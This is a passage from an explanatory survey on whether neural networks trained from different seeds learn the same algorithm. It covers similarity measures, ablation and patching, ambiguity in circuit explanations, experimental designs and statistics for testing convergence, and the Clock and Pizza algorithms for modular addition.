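where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores rotations but is sensitive to stretching. Suppose one network places four inputs at the corners of a square and another places them at the corners of a rectangle ten times as wide as it is high. Both canonical correlations are 1, but CKA is only about 0.71. A later layer could easily undo the stretch, so CKA can understate how much two networks share. CCA has the opposite fault, since it counts a direction with hardly any activity as heavily as the most active one.

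Schiffman used CCA on the cores. For each pair of networks the first two correlations were 0.999 and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96. These figures look decisive, but a control experiment with 12 seeds shows that two of the three come cheaply:

| Three-dimensional subspaces compared | First correlation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces of the trained networks | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
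| Cores extracted from untrained networks | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Cores extracted from trained networks | not separated from controls | not separated from controls | 0.95 |

All the networks receive the same symbols, so some of their activity will correlate regardless of what they have learned. Only the third correlation clearly separated the trained cores from the controls.

High correlation also doesn't show that a network uses the correlated activity. Schiffman applied CCA to the full 64-dimensional activity and found three directions that correlated across seeds. Deleting those directions left accuracy above chance, and keeping only them lowered accuracy.

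### Removing and swapping parts

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Removing a part, or ablation, tests whether the part is necessary, and removing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. The difficulty is choosing what to remove. Schiffman's method, algorithmic core extraction, chooses a subspace in four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activity at one layer. Subtract the average to get a table $H$, which here has 64 columns.
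2. For each input, calculate how much each output score would change if each of the 64 numbers changed slightly. Collect these sensitivities in a second table, $J$.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate patterns and ranks them by size, to the product $HJ^\top$. A pattern ranks high only if the activity varies along it and the output responds to it.
4. Keep the highest-ranked patterns until they account for 99.9% of the total, and convert them back into directions of activity. These directions span the core.

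As a simplified example, if the activity varies by 10 units along a direction but the output doesn't respond to it, that direction scores zero. A direction with a variation of 2 and a sensitivity of 3 scores 6.

The cores of the three Markov networks passed both tests, whereas removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. The 99.9% rule had set the size of the core without using ablation, so the core could have failed these tests. The task did not need such an elaborate method, however, because principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, picked out almost the same subspace.

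Schiffman notes that the two tests do not show that each dimension of the core is necessary, or that the rest of the activity carries no information about the task. The altered activity may also be unlike any activity that normally occurs in the network, in which case the network's failure is weak evidence of how it normally works.

Redundancy can also cause the opposite error, making a part that the intact network uses appear unnecessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that when researchers remove an important attention head, backup heads can contribute more and compensate for the loss.

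Activation patching is a gentler intervention that replaces a part's activity instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the crucial information, then repeats one run with a single part's activity taken from the other. Putting corrupted activity into the normal run tests whether the part is necessary, and putting normal activity into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The results can depend on how the researcher corrupts the activity.

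If a simple linear map translates the core activity of one network into that of another, a researcher can insert the translated activity into the second network and check whether that network then answers the first network's input. Success would show that the two cores play the same causal role, which correlation alone cannot show.

Finding a necessary and sufficient subspace in each of two networks doesn't reveal what either one computes there. A network that sorts a list and one that counts its elements might both have such a subspace.

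### Fitting the dynamics inside the core

Schiffman's last step was to look for a rule inside the core. If $z_t$ is the core activity at step $t$, the rule is the matrix $A$ that best satisfies

$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$$

A change of coordinates $M$ turns $A$ into $MAM^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so researchers can compare two networks without aligning them first.

The chain's eigenvalues are 1, which every Markov chain has, 0.5, and the pair $0.75 \pm 0.25i$. The 0.5 describes how knowledge of whether the current symbol is odd or even fades. If the symbols are numbered 1 to 4 around the ring, an odd symbol is followed by an odd one with probability 0.75 and an even one with probability 0.25. The gap between these probabilities is 0.5, and it halves with each further step. The complex pair describes how knowledge of the position on the ring fades, shrinking by about a fifth and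 turning by about 18 degrees at each step. All three networks reproduced the pair to two decimal places, and their values for the 0.5 eigenvalue were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

Almost any three-dimensional layout of the four symbols would give the same eigenvalues, because the network receives the next symbol from the data rather than computing $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, so $A$ describes how the data move the network's state. The matching eigenvalues are good evidence that all three cores represent the current symbol fully and linearly, but much weaker evidence that the networks share a procedure for using it. The method could be more informative on tasks with several intermediate steps, and Schiffman also applied it to modular addition and language models.

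Another limitation is that the main comparison used only three seeds. If a third of all training runs learned a different algorithm, three runs would still all learn the common one with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. For the 12 seeds in the control experiment, that probability is below 1%. Of the subspaces compared in that experiment, only the cores and their near-identical principal-component versions passed both ablation tests and recovered the chain's eigenvalues.

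### One network can fit many explanations

These comparisons are easier to interpret if each network has a single algorithm to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

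They found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They counted an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might run. This search produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In every match, changing the network's activity had exactly the effect expected under that algorithm.

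The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different functions. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if you count any activity above 0.5 as "true", but AND if you set the threshold at 1.5. The neuron's activity alone doesn't determine which threshold to use.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

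Two-input logic has only four possible cases, so richer tasks might rule out many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also note that an explanation need not be unique to be useful for predicting or controlling a network. But the ambiguity is a serious problem for comparing training runs. If two networks each have thousands of valid explanations, neither a shared explanation nor a pair of different ones is strong evidence about whether they run the same algorithm.

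### Differences that come from the method

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they gave a copying task to five Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. The words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four.

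An automated procedure then looked for the circuit responsible. It starts with every connection in the model and removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. With five models, five sets of words and three samples of each, this produced 75 circuits.

Models seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, although the circuits found for different frequency bands contained different connections and were larger for rarer words. Connections found with one band also helped with the others, and in the four larger models the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activity between bands also showed that the representations were interchangeable. Repeated searches within a single band found different circuits too. The researchers suggest that a model has several redundant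 routes to the same result, and that small differences in the data can affect which one the search keeps.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of them used different parts for the two rules. The tests detected the difference in those six. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed very small differences in accuracy and did not cover individual word positions or features inside a component.

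When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection from the selected parts, including connections that the search rejected. In this experiment, that practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid that different circuits were doing the same job.

These comparisons were all within a single trained model, so they do not show that separately trained models share an algorithm. They do show that a difference between two circuits may come from the search that found them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a similar problem with a method that splits a network's weights into simple components. It cites average similarities of only about 0.5 between the components from two runs of the method on the same network. The paper's own version, aimed at just two prompts, gave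 much more consistent results. A similarity of 0.5 between two separately trained networks is therefore hard to interpret until researchers have measured how similar the method's results are across runs on the same network.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If each network has many valid explanations, one can compare whole families of networks. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To cover approximate equivalence, they measure the distance from each network that fits one explanation to the nearest network that fits the other, then do the same in reverse. The largest of these distances measures how far the two explanations are from being equivalent.

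Nobody can list every such network, so their practical test uses samples. It makes a variant of network 1 by altering parts that do not affect the task, then checks whether network 1's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of network 2. If both networks run the same algorithm, each outcome should be about equally likely. Let $p_1$ be the fraction of trials in which network 1 is closer to its own variant, and $p_2$ the same fraction for network 2. The score, called congruity, is

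$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

The formula gives 1 when both fractions are one half, and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variant. It also gives 1 when one fraction is 1 and the other is 0, so it cannot distinguish this case from the first.

Sun and Toneva tried the test on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks that ran the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one.

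They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activity differ even if they ran the same algorithm.

The test still requires judgement. The researcher chooses which parts to alter when making the variants, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this choice determines the level of detail at which the test compares algorithms.

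### Choosing the level of description

Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm can depend entirely on the level of detail used to describe them. Sun and Toneva prove that if two networks give the same outputs and the researcher can choose any level of description, there is always one at which their explanations coincide. This formalizes the earlier point that agreement is trivial if it requires only correct outputs.

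Requiring a description of the algorithm to include intermediate steps is not enough by itself to tell whether two networks run the same one. Researchers usually test such a description by causal abstraction, looking for a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables under which changing the activity has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

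A powerful map can do the computing itself. Suppose a layer stores two inputs but has not yet combined them. A map that can compute XOR will produce their XOR from this layer, and the researcher may credit the network with a step it has not performed. A linear map cannot do this, which is one argument for allowing only linear maps. But a linear map may also miss a step whose result the network stores in a nonlinear form. The paper concludes that without the restriction to linear maps, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

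Schiffman's three networks run the same algorithm only if the description leaves out the directions they use. Sun and Toneva's four sorting procedures likewise count as one algorithm or four, depending on how detailed the description is. A researcher who chose the level of description after seeing the results could report either convergence or divergence from the same networks, so researchers have to fix that level and the permitted maps before comparing them.

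## What evidence would confirm or refute the claim?

Once researchers have decided how detailed the description of an algorithm should be, they can test whether training repeatedly finds that algorithm. They can train networks from many random seeds and count how often each algorithm appears. They can also disturb a trained network and see whether further training restores its original algorithm. Repeating both experiments with other training setups shows how well the result generalises, and predicting the algorithm before training tests the explanation for why training favours it. Each test is informative only if other explanations predict a different result.

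### Three rival accounts

A task may have several attractors, each with its own basin, so the seed determines which one a run reaches. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports results that fit this account. Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step, found a handful of qualitatively different solutions under identical settings.

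The solutions may instead form a connected valley, along which the weights can change without raising the loss. This is a rival account only if the algorithm changes along the valley, because if every network in the valley runs the same algorithm, the valley is itself the attractor. The algorithm could change if a network contains two circuits that each solve the task and its output is a weighted average of theirs. Every weighting gives the right answers, so training may stop at any mixture of the two.

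A third account is that the final algorithm depends on which circuit happens to form first. That circuit may work well enough that the gradient shrinks before a better one can replace it.

| Test | One attractor | Several attractors | Connected valley | Frozen accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train many seeds | One algorithm in nearly every run | A few distinct algorithms | A continuous range of mixtures | Variants that depend on early training |
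| Push a trained network slightly | It returns | It returns to the algorithm it had | It stays where the push left it | It keeps the early circuit |
| Start from a rival solution | It moves to the favoured algorithm | It stays with the rival | It stays, or drifts if training is noisy | It stays with the rival |
| Change the training setup | The algorithm stays the same over a wide range | The share of runs reaching each one changes | The typical mixture changes | Noisier or longer training reduces the variety |
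| Predict the result from theory | Theory identifies the algorithm | Theory gives a list, and the seed decides | Theory gives the valley but not the stopping point | Early checkpoints predict more than theory does |

### Train many seeds and count the algorithms

Suppose a fraction $q$ of all training runs learn a different algorithm. The chance that $n$ independent runs include none of these exceptions is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of exceptions when all $n$ runs agree:

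$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all in agreement | Upper bound on the rate of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Three matching runs, the number in Schiffman's main comparison, are too few to show that most runs would learn the same algorithm. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs do so takes 29 runs without an exception, and showing it for 99% takes 299. These figures assume that researchers classify every network correctly. If their method misclassifies one network in 20, then 100 runs that all learn the same algorithm will produce about five false exceptions.

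One real exception refutes the claim that every run learns the same algorithm, but it has little effect on the claim that most runs do. If one run in 20 is an exception, the 95% upper confidence bound on the exception rate is about 22%, compared with 14% if there are none. Researchers should therefore decide before training what rate of agreement would count as success.

Studies that test the claim need to count how often runs agree separately for each property they compare. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every run the slowest rhythm had a distinct population of neurons, but the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run. This is evidence that training converges on the distinct population but not on the switching mechanism.

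If runs differ, comparing ordinary seeds does not show why, because each seed changes several things at once. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes. The seed changed both the initial weights and the contents of the training sequences, because the software shuffled documents before packing them together.

Evolutionary biologists have an experimental design that separates chance from contingency, the dependence of an outcome on where evolution started. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021), Xie, Pu and colleagues selected six related proteins for new binding behaviour, with four repeats for each. They measured chance by comparing repeats from the same protein, and contingency by comparing results from different starting proteins. All 24 experiments produced the intended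 binding, but 73 of the 100 recorded mutations appeared in only one experiment.

A comparable design for networks would train one network on each combination of, say, five sets of initial weights and four data orders. If the algorithm changes with the initial weights but not with the data order, the initial weights are responsible. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which some runs differ only in their initial weights and others only in data order.

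### Disturb the network and see whether it returns

Near a resting point, the effect of a small push depends on the curvature of the loss. If the curvature in some direction is $c$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the displacement $\delta$ to

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta c)\,\delta_t$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, gradient descent shrinks a displacement to 0.5% of its original size in 50 steps. Over the same number of steps, the displacement does not change along a flat valley, where the curvature is zero, and grows about 117-fold where the curvature is −1 and the loss falls away on both sides. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) applies the same reasoning to networks near the end of training.

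This formula describes weights rather than algorithms. To test algorithms, researchers could adapt the copy-and-disturb experiment of Kwok and colleagues. They should check immediately after the disturbance that the algorithm has changed, because otherwise the experiment can't show whether training finds it again. At the end, they should compare the copies' algorithms as well as measure the loss barrier between them. They should also vary the size, timing and direction of the disturbance, because Kwok and colleagues found that its effect depends on direction late in training.

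A harder test is to start training from a rival solution. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones. Plain SGD stayed near the memorising solution, but with weight decay and altered copies of the images, the starting point had almost no effect on final accuracy. Researchers should run such tests from each of two rival solutions, A and B. If A is the only attractor, networks should end up at A from either start.

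An algorithm can be an attractor to a greater or lesser degree. *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) calls a network's growth "attractor-like" when its final number of neurons depends less on its initial size. For algorithms, one could compare how often training reaches algorithm A from different starting points. If A emerges in 95% of runs that start from random weights and 90% of runs that start from algorithm B, it is a strong attractor. If the second figure is 5%, the outcome depends largely on the starting point.

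A network moved away from a learned algorithm may fail to return to it only because training has stalled. Ordinary SGD stalls at any solution that fits every example perfectly, so a network placed there will stay whether or not training normally favours that solution. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) shows that adding noise to the labels lets the network move, but an experiment that does this tests training with label noise, not the original procedure.

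A disturbed network may also fail to relearn the task. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), about 90% of trained networks of the smallest possible size failed to relearn the task after the sign of one weight was flipped. This is evidence that the solution is fragile, but not that training tends toward another algorithm. A larger network might have had enough spare neurons to recover.

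The hardest accounts to tell apart are that training has several attractors and that the learned algorithm is a frozen accident, since both predict that a finished network will keep its algorithm. Raising the learning rate or adding noise could separate them. A better circuit should then replace a frozen one, which should rarely return, whereas networks with two comparable attractors should switch between them in both directions.

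### Change the training setup

If a hundred runs at one setting all learn the same algorithm, the rate of exceptions is at most about 3%, but only for that setting. Testing three values each of width, optimiser, regularisation and dataset would require 81 combinations, or 1,620 runs with 20 seeds per combination. Changing one factor at a time from a standard setting needs only 180 runs but misses effects that appear when two factors change together. Drawing a new combination at random for every run would also require fewer runs. A hundred matching runs would then limit exceptions to about 3% across the whole range, although they could still be common in a small part of it.

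An algorithm can be an attractor even if gradient descent doesn't find it under every training setting. A narrower network may be unable to run the algorithm, and changing the weight decay changes the quantity that training minimises, which can change the favoured solution. The claim therefore has to specify the range of settings it applies to. It also has to specify the task, because in *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019), all networks learned to produce a brief oscillation in the same way, but they learned logical AND in several ways.

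Agreement across settings is weak evidence for the claim if the architecture can run only one algorithm at the chosen level of description. Researchers can rule this out by building or training at least one working alternative. Varying the usual settings may not produce one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) argues that such variation sometimes yields distinct solutions but probably misses many realistic ones.

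### Predict the favoured solution before training

The free-energy and weight-decay explanations should let researchers predict which algorithm training will favour. A researcher could construct two candidate solutions, calculate the squared norm and local learning coefficient of each, and record the predictions before training. This test is most useful when one candidate has the smaller norm and the other has the lower learning coefficient, because the two explanations then make opposite predictions. An even stronger test would be to predict that the favoured solution changes when the amount of data crosses some threshold.

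Some successful predictions are only indirect evidence. Schiffman's theory of grokking implies that the delay between memorising and generalising is inversely proportional to weight decay. In experiments with 12 seeds, the delay varied as weight decay to the power −0.95, close to the predicted −1. But earlier work had already observed a similar relation. The prediction also concerns how long training takes rather than which algorithm it finds, and another theory could imply the same delay.

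A theory can also predict that several solutions are equally favored, as it does for the frequencies in modular addition when training covers the full table. If runs with different seeds learned different frequencies, that would confirm the prediction but count against strong universality.

### Confounds

Networks with the same architecture and data can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the algorithm they learn. Simon and colleagues raise the possibility that a network's internal structure mostly reflects the structure of the data. To control for this, researchers can repeat the comparison on untrained networks and on networks trained on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Any similarity that also appears in these networks does not depend on having learned the task.

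*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such controls because many methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The control can take little compute. If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomised versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

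Researchers may also be biased toward finding the mechanism they expect. Schiffman points out that earlier work on modular addition had to guess the mechanism before designing tests for it, and such tests can overlook an alternative. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found striking similarities between four seeds but examined one more closely than the others. It acknowledges a tension between wanting to find universality and wanting to notice real differences. It would help to examine every seed equally closely, set the criteria in advance, and have the networks classified by someone who doesn't know which result the theory predicts.

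Leaving out failed runs can make agreement look more common than it is. In Lakkapragada's grokking experiment, even if every network that grokked learned the same algorithm, training would have reached it in only about a third of runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* reports stable patterns across its standard seeds after excluding one anomalous run. It had three standard-seed runs at the anomalous run's model size, so the exclusion left two, and two matching runs are compatible with an exception rate of up to 78%. Readers can make this calculation because the paper discloses the anomaly.

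An unreliable method can make two networks' circuits look different when they are the same, so a comparison needs a baseline from repeated runs of the method on one network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its procedure, which is designed to withstand small changes in the dataset, 40 times for each of 100 image classes. On average, two circuits for the same class shared 97% of their combined parts. Given that baseline, an overlap of 50% between two networks would reflect a real difference in their circuits.

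### What a refutation looks like at each level

If two networks give systematically different answers, they have not learned the same function, so no single algorithm could explain all their behaviour. Networks can differ in this way even when their accuracy is similar. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was mostly consistent across random seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Answering such questions draws on many abilities, though, so the networks could still share a mechanism for a narrower task such as copying a word.

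Refuting convergence on one algorithm requires networks that solve the task equally well but use different intermediate steps, at a level of detail fixed beforehand. If interventions confirmed that, of 100 networks trained from different seeds, 70 checked a list by counting its elements and 30 by sorting them, this would rule out a single attractor for that setup. It would also rule out weak universality if counting and sorting were different kinds of algorithm at the chosen level. If all 100 networks counted but did not return to counting after a small disturbance, counting would be the usual outcome of training but not an attractor in the strict sense.

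Finding different features or circuits in different training runs would refute strong universality but not weak universality. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* asks whether two teams using the same architecture and data would get the same attention heads. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* predicts that features from different runs match after a rotation, so failure to find a suitable rotation would count against it, provided the search could have found one. Different circuits are weaker evidence against a shared algorithm. In the Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections common to several circuits moved towards the answer, layer by layer, almost exactly as the full circuits did, with correlations above 0.99.

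Different weights alone refute none of these claims.

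## Do networks trained on modular addition all find the same algorithm?

Modular addition is clock-face arithmetic, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number $p$, the modulus. With $p = 7$, the sum of 6 and 3 is 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. A network trained on this task receives two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and scores each of the $p$ possible answers. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so at the start of training it has no information that 3 comes just before 4.

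Addition modulo $p$ has only $p^2$ input pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and then check its answer to every one. Even so, they have disagreed since 2023 about whether networks solve the task in one way or several.

### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed small transformers trained on modular addition and found that the networks add by rotation. The researchers supported this account by examining the networks' weights and activations and by removing chosen frequencies. Other researchers later named the method the Clock. It has three steps, shown here for $p = 7$, $a = 6$, $b = 3$ and frequency $k = 1$.

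1. Place each number on a circle, at the angle $2\pi k/p$ times the number. Neighbouring numbers are then 51.4 degrees apart, so 6 lies at 308.6 degrees and 3 at 154.3 degrees. Their coordinates are (0.62, −0.78) and (−0.90, 0.43).
2. Add the two angles. A network that stores coordinates rather than angles can do this by multiplication, using the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

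   The result is the point (−0.22, 0.97), at 102.9 degrees, which is where the number 2 lies.
3. Compare this point with the position of every candidate answer $c$. The score is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

   It reaches its maximum of 1 at $c = 2$. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62.

One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer's lead shrinks quickly as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 113, which Chughtai and colleagues give as the one used in the original work, the lead would be only 0.0015. A second frequency helps because it puts different numbers next to each other. For $p = 7$ and $k = 2$, the answers 1 and 3 score −0.22 instead of 0.62, and adding the two frequencies' scores raises the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The original transformers used between three and eight frequencies.

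The second step requires multiplication, which most parts of a network cannot do directly. Attention can do it because it multiplies information from each position by a weight that depends on the input.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so attention could add the two inputs but not multiply them. Both models learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but Model A did not behave as a model using the Clock algorithm would.

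They called its method the Pizza. The first step is the same as before. The second is to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which for 6 and 3 is (−0.14, −0.17). This point is 0.22 from the centre, at 231.4 degrees. The midpoints for 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 4 + 5, which also make 2, are at different distances from the centre but on the same line through it. Every answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

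The network still has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Two midpoints on opposite sides of the centre can have the same answer, so it needs a calculation that ignores the sign. Absolute values do this, and a pair of ReLU units can compute one by adding the positive parts of $x$ and $-x$. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

which doubles the midpoint's angle without multiplying the inputs. Doubling 231.4 degrees and removing a full turn gives 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2 again. The score is then approximately

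$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the example, that distance is 0.22 for frequency 1 and 0.90 for frequency 2.

| Score for the answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
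| Pizza, frequency 1 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pizza, frequency 2 | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pizza, both frequencies | −0.86 | −0.06 | 1.12 | −0.06 | −0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.08, so a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 0.76. The worst case is a pair of numbers opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus no pair is exactly opposite, but for $p = 59$ the pairs closest to opposite keep less than 3% of their score at that frequency. The Pizza therefore needs several frequencies, chosen so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

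### Evidence that the two models differ

One of the two measures Zhong and colleagues used to tell the algorithms apart is gradient symmetricity, the cosine similarity between a score's sensitivity to the first input, $a$, and to the second, $b$. If the network uses only the sum of the inputs' coordinates, a small change to either input has the same effect, so the similarity should be close to 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$, so the similarity should be lower. The measured value was 0.99 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B.

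Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference explains almost all of the variation, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests each network with its representation of the numbers reduced to one circle at a time. Model A failed for particular values of $a - b$, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Since the formulas differ by only one factor, even a fairly good fit to the Clock is weak evidence that a network uses it.

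Model A answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. It ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and each compensated for the others' errors. It also had three further circles, on which nearly opposite points from a main circle became neighbours. With all six, it answered every question correctly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these extra circles formed early in training to repair the main ones and that weight decay later made most of them redundant.

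### A sharp switch between Clock and Pizza

To see what determined the choice, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between these two extremes. They mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, using a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$$

Here $M$ is the table of attention weights the network computes and $J$ is a table of ones. At a fixed width of 128, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as $\alpha$ rose. In a second set of runs, with widths from 32 to 512, wider networks switched at a higher $\alpha$, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that widening the network makes its ordinary layers more capable but does little for attention, which still supplies single numbers as weights.

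The sharp boundary suggests that a network's design mostly determines which algorithm it learns. If the random seed determined this, both algorithms would appear at every setting. But after several attempts, Zhong and colleagues trained a network of width 1,024 that met both their criteria for the Pizza despite having full attention. They also suggest that networks near the boundary may be hybrids that run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

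These results cover only some of the trained networks. Before plotting the boundary, Zhong and colleagues excluded networks whose number representations did not follow clean waves. Of the networks that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer remained, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the excluded networks seemed to arrange the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

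The theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also from 2023, treats the trigonometric method of Nanda and colleagues as the only general solution to modular addition. It assumes that the only other circuits that matter for the loss are those that memorise. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that rediscovering a familiar algorithm is "not inevitable".

### One template for both algorithms

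McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Their account starts with single neurons. In what they call the simple neuron model, the input to a neuron, before the ReLU, is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, both with the same frequency $f$:

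$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{n} + \phi_L\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{n} + \phi_R\right)$$

Here $n$ is the modulus, and the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set where each wave peaks. Relabelling the numbers removes the difference between neurons with different frequencies. For example, when $f = 2$ and $n = 7$, counting in steps of 4 modulo 7 gives the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The neuron's wave has frequency 1 in this order, because $2 \times 4$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

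The relabelling leads to their central idea, the approximate coset. An ordinary coset here is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when you divide them by a factor of the modulus. For $n = 6$ and the factor 3, the cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A prime modulus has no useful factors, so McCracken and colleagues relax the definition. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours in the relabelled order,

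$$\{c - k_1d,\ \dots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \dots,\ c + k_2d\}$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. In the example, a wave that peaks at 0 is positive only at 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours in steps of 4.

The Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10, because only 10 is in both cosets (the sets of numbers that leave those remainders). McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets. For 6 + 3 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3; frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6; and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets, and a network finds it by adding the scores rather than comparing the sets. They call this method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and they regard the Clock and the Pizza as different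 ways of carrying it out.

### How many frequencies a network needs

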